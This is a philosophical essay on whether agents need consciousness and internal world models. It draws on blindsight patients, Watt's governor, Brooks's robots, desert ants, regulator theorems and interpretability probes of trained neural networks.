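Rats cannot tell anyone what they feel, so some of the best evidence on whether action needs experience comes from people with brain damage. Blindsight, the ability to respond to things one reports not seeing, results from damage to the primary visual cortex and usually affects only part of the visual field. In 1974 the psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz and his colleagues described a man they called DB. Surgeons had removed part of his primary visual cortex on one side. When the researchers persuaded him to guess, he could point to lights he said he could not see and distinguish an X from an O. He was astonished when they told him how well he had done. Another patient, GY, could say which way a spot was moving in more than 90% of trials in some experiments, where guessing would be right in 50%.

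A patient called TN lost the primary visual cortex on both sides of his brain after two strokes, and normally used a stick to get around. In 2008 Beatrice de Gelder and her colleagues asked him to walk down a corridor where they had put boxes and other objects. He walked around all of them without his stick, and afterwards did not seem to know that he had avoided anything.

Carbon monoxide from a faulty heater damaged the brain of the patient DF in 1988. She can see colours and textures, but she cannot recognise the shapes of objects or tell which way they slant. In 1991 Melvyn Goodale, David Milner and their colleagues tested her with a disc that had a slot in it, which they could turn to any angle. They first asked her to hold a card and turn it to match the slot without reaching toward it. Her answers varied widely and bore little relation to the slot's angle. They then asked her to post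 the card through the slot. She began turning it as soon as she started reaching, and it arrived at the right angle almost as reliably as it did for people with normal sight.

DF showed the same pattern with blocks of different widths. When she picked up a block, she opened her finger and thumb to suit its width. But when the researchers asked her to show them the width the same way, without picking up the block, her answers were unrelated to it. Milner and Goodale concluded that the brain has one visual pathway for recognising things and another for controlling movements, and that DF's injury had mainly damaged the first. Some later researchers have argued that the difference between the two tasks depends partly on what she can feel when her hand reaches a block, so the two pathways may be less separate than her results first suggested.

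DF turned her wrist using information about the slot's angle that she apparently did not experience. But she knew that there was a slot, could feel the card in her hand, and had understood the request to post it. The information about the angle is like the calculations behind an ordinary reach for a cup, which Dung does not count among a person's reasons for reaching. Her case shows that a conscious agent can act with the help of unconscious vision, but not that a person could have the goal of posting the card without being conscious of anything.

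People with blindsight are similarly limited, because they seldom act on what is in their blind field unless someone prompts them. Philosophers often give the example of a thirsty patient who doesn't reach for a glass of water there, though he might guess correctly if asked whether it was a glass. DF's unconscious vision is also limited in time. Her grip no longer matched a block's width if she had to wait about two seconds after it disappeared before pretending to pick it up. These findings support Bayne's claim that only conscious states contribute directly to the central coordination of what a person does. His use of agency as a marker of consciousness partly depends on this claim.

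But prompting may not always be necessary. Nicholas Humphrey spent several years with Helen, a monkey who had lost almost all of her primary visual cortex. She seemed blind at first, but eventually she could run round a room full of obstacles and pick up currants from the floor without being told to guess. She could not say whether she saw them. In 1995, Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig tried to find out what other monkeys saw after damage to one side of the brain. These monkeys could touch the position of a light in the affected half of their vision with great accuracy. But when they could also signal that there had been no light, they usually gave that signal for lights on the affected side. So they may have been locating lights that they did not consciously see, although they too were responding to a task that people had set them.

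Block has imagined a patient who learns to prompt himself. This patient would find himself knowing that there was a glass on his left, without any visual experience of it, and would reach for it when he was thirsty. Nobody has found such a person, but the description seems coherent. If it is, the difficulty real patients have in starting an action may come from how human brains route information, not from the nature of action.

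Some philosophers and psychologists doubt that blindsight is unconscious. The philosopher Ian Phillips argues that it is very degraded conscious vision, which patients are reluctant to call seeing. A patient could deny seeing a light and still guess well where it is. Suppose the brain's signal from a patch of the visual field averages 0 when the patch is dark and 1.5 when it is lit, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. If one of two patches is lit and the patient picks the one with the stronger signal, he will be right about 86% of the time. If he says "I see it" only when a signal exceeds 3, he will deny seeing the light about 93% of the time. He might experience something faint in all these trials and be cautious about reporting it.

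Cowey and Paul Azzopardi tested this explanation on GY in 1997. Even after allowing for his caution, they found that he was better at choosing which of two intervals contained a stationary target than at saying whether a target was there. People with normal sight did not show this difference when they looked at very faint targets, so caution alone does not seem to explain GY's results. However, GY has sometimes said he is aware of something when an object moves quickly on his blind side, so a high score is not always a sign of unconscious vision.

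Even if a patient's blindsight were certainly unconscious, it would be evidence only about the perception of objects. Dickinson and Balleine's hypothesis is about the value of outcomes, and the patients in these experiments had ordinary desires and could feel pleasure. In a more relevant experiment in 2007, Mathias Pessiglione and his colleagues offered people money for squeezing a handgrip. Before each squeeze, they briefly showed a picture of a pound or a penny to indicate how much was at stake. People squeezed harder for the pound even when the picture had appeared too briefly for them to say which coin it was. The size of a reward can apparently affect how hard people work without their being aware of it. But the participants all knew they were working for money, and they had presumably enjoyed spending it before.

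## Whether a capable agent must represent its world

A program can imitate Balleine's rats without pleasure or disgust, but it needs a record of what each lever produces. A model of the world may therefore be one feature of biological agency that machines need as much as animals do, though some machines work very well without one.

### A steam engine and a can collector

In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the steam engine as his example. A cotton mill needed its engine to run at a steady speed even when the steam pressure rose or half the looms stopped. A modern programmer might solve the problem like this.

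1. Measure the engine's speed.
2. Compare it with the desired speed.
3. If the two differ, calculate how far to open or close the steam valve.
4. Move the valve and start again.

James Watt's governor, from 1788, has no such steps. The engine turns a vertical spindle that carries two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at the end. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing out and up, and a linkage from the arms closes the valve. When the engine slows, the balls sink and the valve opens. At a steady speed, the angle θ between each arm and the spindle satisfies

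cos θ = g / (lω²)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8), l is the length of the arm in metres and ω is the spindle's speed in radians per second. Arms 0.3 metres long settle at about 48 degrees when the spindle makes 67 turns a minute, and at about 59 degrees when it makes 76.

Van Gelder denied that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed. The formula relating them holds only once the engine has settled, and until then the arms and the engine continuously change each other. He suggested that brains might control bodies in a similar way. The philosopher William Bechtel replied that the arms do carry information about the speed, and that the valve uses it. If somebody jammed the arms at 48 degrees, the valve would stay set for 67 turns a minute however fast the engine ran, which looks rather like a mistake. Bechtel's reading seems fair, but it shows only that the governor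 measures the current speed. The governor has no model of what would happen if the valve moved differently, so it could not open the valve at five to eight to prepare for looms that start at eight. It doesn't need such a model, because the only thing it has to control, the engine's speed, acts on it continuously.

In the late 1980s, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, built robots by connecting sensors to motors in layers. Earlier robots had used cameras to build a map, planned a route on it and only then moved, which was slow and went wrong when somebody moved a chair. The lowest layer of Brooks's robot Allen kept it away from obstacles, the next made it wander, and a third sent it toward distant places. Another robot, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from people's desks. Its hand closed whenever something interrupted a beam of light between its fingers, without a command from a central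 program, so Herbert would also take a can that a person held out to it. In *Intelligence without representation* (1991), Brooks argued that a robot can use the world as its own best model, because the robot can always look again.

This approach produced useful robots. A company that Brooks had helped to found began selling the Roomba vacuum cleaner in 2002, and early models cleaned millions of floors by spiralling, following walls and bouncing off furniture. But in 2015 the company added a camera and a map, so that a Roomba could clean in rows, go off to recharge and return to where it had stopped. Brooks's student Maja Matarić had given a layered robot a map of landmarks a quarter of a century earlier. In 1994 the philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio explained that direct connections work when everything relevant to a problem is in front of the sensors, but fail for "representation-hungry"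 problems, which involve things that are absent or merely possible.

### How a desert ant gets home

The ant *Cataglyphis* faces this kind of problem every day. It searches the salt pans of North Africa for dead insects, sometimes more than 100 metres from its nest, and it cannot see the entrance from that far away. A scent trail would soon evaporate in the heat, so the slime mould's method of marking the ground would not help. Yet once the ant finds food, it runs home in a nearly straight line.

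It does this by keeping a running total of its outward journey. The ant gets its direction from the pattern of polarised light in the sky and its distance from its steps. If each stretch of the journey is an arrow v, with a length and a direction, the way home is

H = −(v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ)

Suppose an ant leaves its nest and walks 20 metres east, 30 north, 10 east and 10 north. It has walked 70 metres, and its nest is now 30 metres west and 40 metres south, a straight-line distance of √(30² + 40²) = 50 metres.

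Rüdiger Wehner and his colleagues tested this by catching ants at a feeder and releasing them elsewhere. The ants ran in the direction and for roughly the distance that would have taken them home from the feeder. If somebody carried the ant in the example 100 metres east before releasing it, it would run its 50 metres, stop 100 metres east of the nest, and search there in widening loops.

In 2006 Matthias Wittlinger, Wehner and Harald Wolf trained the ants to walk 10 metres along a channel from the nest to some food, then changed the length of their stride before the walk back. At the food, they glued pig bristles to some ants' legs as stilts and cut other ants' legs short. On the way back, ants with normal legs began searching for the nest after about 10.2 metres, ants on stilts after about 15.3, and ants on stumps after about 5.8. When the altered ants later walked both out and back on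 their new legs, they got the distance about right.

The ant's running total meets the usual conditions for a representation. It stands for the position of the nest, it is wrong when the ant is put on stilts, and the ant follows it anyway. A sceptic could answer that the total is a correct record of steps, just as a bacterium's chemical comparison may be a correct record of the last few seconds. But the ant can use the same record to head home, to correct its course after going round an obstacle, and, in reverse, to return to the food on its next trip. It is hard to explain all these uses without mentioning where the nest and the food are.

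The ants' solution does not establish that every agent must solve the problem that way, but the reason for it does not depend on ancestry. An agent that cannot sense its target needs another source of information about which way to go. That could be a trail or a satellite signal, but if the surroundings provide no such source, the information has to be inside the agent.

### The good regulator theorem

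Researchers have tried since 1970 to turn reasons like this into proofs. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) claimed that anyone who designs a good controller has to build a model, and that the brain must therefore learn by forming models of its surroundings. The title became a slogan, but the paper's theorem proves much less than the title states.

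They consider a system that is in some state S, which varies by chance. A regulator responds with an action R, and the two together determine an outcome Z. Conant and Ashby call the regulator successful if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which they measure by entropy:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Suppose a third of days are cold, a third mild and a third hot, and a caretaker must keep a village hall comfortable. He does the right thing on mild and hot days, but on cold days he tosses a coin to decide whether to light the boiler. The hall is comfortable five days in six and chilly one day in six, so the entropy of its state is about 0.65 bits. If he always lights the boiler on cold days, the hall is always comfortable and the entropy is 0.

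The proof generalises this. Whenever a regulator leaves it to chance which of two outcomes follows from the same state, it could lower the entropy by always producing the one that is more common overall. If two actions produce the same outcome, choosing between them at random is a needless complication. So the simplest of the best regulators always responds to the same state in the same way:

R = h(S)

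Conant and Ashby's theorem shows only that the simplest optimal regulator chooses its actions from the system's states by a rule h, and they call such a regulator a model of the system. But h can assign the same action to every state. If a cellar stays at 12 degrees in all weather, the simplest and best way to regulate it is to do nothing, which is not a model of the weather in the ordinary sense. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* adds that a thermostat that reliably heated a room to 350 degrees Fahrenheit would also count as successful, because the theorem judges success by entropy, which measures only how predictable the outcome is.

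In *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth repaired the theorem by separating the time when the regulator learns about the system from the time when it learns what it has to do. Suppose a courier can take notes from a map in the morning but has to leave the map at the depot, and learns the delivery address only later. If there is only one possible address, she can write down a list of turns. If it could be any address in town, the variety of possible deliveries forces her to record everything about the streets that could affect a route, and it is then reasonable to call her notes a model.

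Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) proved in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that whenever an agent succeeds at regulating something, an observer can interpret the agent as having and updating beliefs about its surroundings. The theorem covers machines that seem to have no model, like the governor, but only because the beliefs may be trivial and the observer supplies them. The result is closer to Dennett's intentional stance than to a discovery about what is inside the machine.

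### A proof about versatile agents

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a result much closer to the slogan. The term "world model" is loose, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people apply it to video generators and simulators as well as to predictive models. Richens and colleagues use it to mean a set of estimates of P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. They make the following assumptions.

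- The surroundings have a finite number of states, the agent always sees which one they are in, and it can get from any state to any other. The probabilities never change.
- The agent accepts goals that consist of several steps in order, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or that offer a choice between such sequences. The length of the longest sequence is n.
- For every goal of length up to n, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would.
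- The agent doesn't choose at random.

Nothing in the list concerns what the agent is made of, how it works or how anyone trained it.

The proof gives a procedure for extracting the model from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot can push a sticky door, and an observer wants to know how often a push opens it. The observer cannot look inside the robot but can set it a goal with two options. The robot must press a red or a blue button, then push the door 20 times. If it pressed red, it succeeds when the door opens at most r times, and if it pressed blue, it succeeds when the door opens more than r times. The table shows what a perfect robot does if a push opens the door 35% of the time.

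| r | Chance of at most r openings | Chance of more than r openings | Button it presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 75% | blue |
| 6 | 42% | 58% | blue |
| 7 | 60% | 40% | red |
| 8 | 76% | 24% | red |

The robot changes buttons between 6 and 7, so the observer can infer that a push works about 30 to 35% of the time. More pushes would narrow the range. The observer can reconstruct the complete model by doing the same for every action in every state.

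Richens and colleagues prove that each estimate P̂ is close to the true probability P:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a door that opens 35% of the time, the limits work out as follows.

| Longest goal, n | Success compared with the best possible agent | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 80% | 17 percentage points |
| 101 | 80% | 8 points |
| 2,001 | 80% | 2 points |
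| 2,001 | 10% | 5 points |

The length of an agent's goals matters more here than how reliably it achieves them. An agent that does badly at very long goals must still know the door better than one that does well at short ones. But even a capable agent may know very little about rare events. If something happens once in 1,000 tries, an agent with n = 101 and 80% success can misjudge its probability by half a percentage point, five times the true figure.

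The theorem does not apply to agents that look only one step ahead. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work next, but not how likely. If the red switch opens a hatch more often than the blue one, the agent presses red, whether red works 90% of the time or 30%. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody could recover the probabilities from even a perfect agent of this kind. The theorem also does not apply to the governor, because nobody can give it a new goal, or to Herbert, which had only one job. They are therefore not counterexamples, and the theorem gives no reason to think that they contain hidden models.

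Real agents rarely meet the third assumption, because they fail completely at some goals. To test whether this matters, Richens and colleagues trained agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the formula guaranteed nothing. The researchers could still recover the model with a small average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

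Others have relaxed the remaining assumptions. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) allowed agents to choose at random, provided that they do more than half as well as the best possible agent. An agent that tossed a coin between the two buttons would always achieve at least half the best possible success, but its choices would reveal nothing about a world model. Above that limit, randomness makes the estimate less precise, but the model can still be recovered. For the 35% door and 20 pushes, a random agent with 80% success might change its preferred button anywhere between 5 and 8.

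Cifuentes also extended the proof to agents that cannot see everything. The theorem then covers even a robot to which every place looks the same. This robot can choose a button and wander at random, because it has unlimited time and will eventually push the door often enough. It needs its knowledge only to choose the button. Cifuentes points out that the result might fail if slowness were penalized, and that an agent whose goals concern only what it observes need not know the world behind its observations. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, show that such an agent must at least have a model that predicts what it will observe, if it can restart repeatedly and is optimal on a rich enough set of goals.

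Coping with new surroundings takes more knowledge than coping with new goals. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proved that an agent that adapts to many kinds of change must have learned approximately what causes what. A sailor whose barometer always works needs to know only that low readings and storms go together. If someone might tamper with the barometer, she also needs to know that the reading does not cause the storm.

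### Whether a recoverable model is a representation

In a plain-language summary of the conference version, *General agents need world models*, the researchers conclude that there is "no capability without understanding". The paper itself is worded more carefully. It states that the proof shows that the agent's choices encode a model, but does not show whether the agent uses that model to plan or what the agent knows.

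A representation has to stand for something, be able to get it wrong, and guide behaviour. The recovered model does well on the first two conditions. Its numbers match the probabilities of real events, and Richens and colleagues show how it could be mistaken. If the agent acts consistently on its beliefs, the same procedure recovers those beliefs, whether or not they are true. A robot that wrongly thought the door opened half the time would change buttons at around 10 openings instead of 7.

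The third condition is the difficulty. A robot could look up its actions in an enormous table that lists the right action for every goal and every possible history. It would satisfy the theorem, and an observer could extract the door's 35% from its choices. But the robot would never use an estimate of 35% to act, because no entry in the table records one, although whoever wrote the table may have used the figure.

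Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, reply that no realistic agent could work like this. They treat a world model as a requirement for deliberate agency, such as deciding whether to walk to work or take the bus. A table would need a separate entry for every combination of weather, traffic and purpose. With just 30 yes-or-no facts, there are more than a billion combinations for each goal. A system that stores the fact that rain makes walking worse can apply it to all of them. This is a good argument, but it depends on limits to memory and training that aren't part of the theorem. The argument makes it very likely that a capable agent uses compact information about its world, without guaranteeing that the information takes the form of a map or a list of probabilities.

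Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, agree that behaviour alone can mislead, since very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. They propose another requirement, that the system's rules for handling information must themselves change with experience, which is much like Floridi and Sanders's adaptability. Most agents may get their models by learning, but the robot at the sticky door could keep using its model after its training had finished.

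### Looking inside trained networks

To find out whether a particular network uses a model, researchers have to look inside it. They usually start with a probe, a small separate program that learns to read some fact from the network's internal activity. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The lists never showed the board, but the network learned to predict legal moves, and a probe could read from its activity which squares were black, white or empty.

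A successful probe shows that the network's activity carries the information, but not that the network uses it, because networks also carry information that doesn't affect what they do. Li and colleagues therefore altered the activity so that the probe read a different board, and the network began to predict moves that were legal on the altered board. This is strong evidence that the network had a representation of the board and used it.

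Accurate prediction does not always involve a general model, though. In 2025 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on simulated orbits, and it learned to predict where planets would go next. When they trained it further to calculate the forces on the planets, its answers did not follow Newton's law of gravity, and the law implied by those answers changed between samples of solar systems. The network had apparently learned shortcuts that worked for orbits. This fits the theorem, which applies only to agents that can handle many different goals, because predicting the next position is a single task.

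A model of the present is also different from foresight. Adam Johnson and David Redish found in 2007 that when a rat pauses at a fork in a maze, activity in its hippocampus can represent positions ahead along one path and then along the other. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) looked for something comparable in language models, asking whether a model about to choose one path represents where the other would have led.

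Sion described simple mazes in which a first move, A or B, led through several named stops to a reward. Each model had to answer with a single letter. Three models did little better than guessing even on the easiest mazes, so Sion used a fourth, Google's Gemma-4-31B, which solved all 60 two-step mazes and 48 of 60 four-step mazes. He recorded its activity just before it answered and trained a probe to identify the second stop on the path it was about to reject.

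The probe had to pick the right stop out of six for both of two related mazes, so guessing would succeed on 1/6 × 1/6, or about 2.8%, of pairs. The probe succeeded on 2.0% of the 293 pairs that Sion had set aside for the final test. A much simpler program, which used only seven features of the text and the model's answer, succeeded on 19.5%. The test failed by the standard Sion had set in advance.

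This was weak evidence about the model, because the probe could not reliably identify even stops on the path the model had chosen. A better probe identified the rejected stop correctly in up to 69% of pairs. But each maze had only two second stops, one on each path, so a probe could find the rejected stop by identifying the chosen one and picking the other. A program that did this scored 82%, so the better probe may have used no information about the rejected path.

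Sion then designed mazes in which the rejected path divided, with one continuation leading to a reward and the other to a dead end. Paired mazes swapped the two continuations and left the chosen path unchanged, so elimination no longer worked and guessing would be right half the time. The new probe passed its checks: it identified the first stop on the chosen path from twelve candidates 89% of the time, and the correct continuation of that path 76% of the time. For the rejected path it scored 52%, which is not distinguishable from guessing. That score rose to 70% when the lines that differed came earlier in the description, before the names of the stops.

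One explanation is that Gemma had already dropped the losing path by the time it answered. Another is that it found the larger reward and worked backwards, which would not require it to represent the other path. It may also have held the information in a form that the probe could not read. Sion draws no conclusion about whether the model imagines its options, and cites a 2026 study by Ustaomeroglu and colleagues which found that language models keep information about correct continuations they don't use. Because he did not alter the model's activity, even a score of 100% would not have shown whether the information affected its choice.

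Researchers have tested whether trained networks represent what they will do later. In 2025 Thomas Bush and colleagues studied a network that had learned by trial and error to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can easily get one permanently stuck. The network had no built-in world model. Probes could read from its activity where it would later walk and push boxes, and when the researchers wrote in a different route, the network tended to follow it. In the same year Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Activity for the word "rabbit" appeared before the model began the line, which then ended with that word. When the researchers suppressed that activity, the model wrote a different line that ended with "habit".

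The Sokoban network and Claude therefore both represented something several steps ahead, and that representation guided their steps toward it. Neither experiment shows that the system compared several futures before choosing one, as Johnson and Redish's rats may have done. But people often plan without considering every option when they choose, and a system can too.

### Which requirement carries over to machines

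An agent that can reach many goals, some of them many steps away, has to carry information about what its actions lead to. The reasons concern goals and probabilities rather than animals, and they apply whatever the agent is made of. They therefore meet the kind of test that Mariscal sets for generalising from a single example of life. In practice, such an agent will almost certainly also use the information, because acting without it would require a table too large to store. Experiments on several networks have shown that they do use it.

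An agent needs a model of its world to be capable, but simple agents can do without one. A bacterium needs no model of its pond to reach food, and if Burge is right that agency came before representation, the earliest agents had none. Davoody Beni's account of agency as a functional kind proposes that modelling is what makes something an agent. The proofs don't show this, because they start from agents that already pursue goals.

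No comparable proof exists for the other features of biological agency. An ant needs neurons to add up its steps, but a robot can compute the same sum without them. Programs can learn what a food is worth without feelings, though rats may need them. The method for extracting a world model from an agent also works whether or not the agent feels anything.
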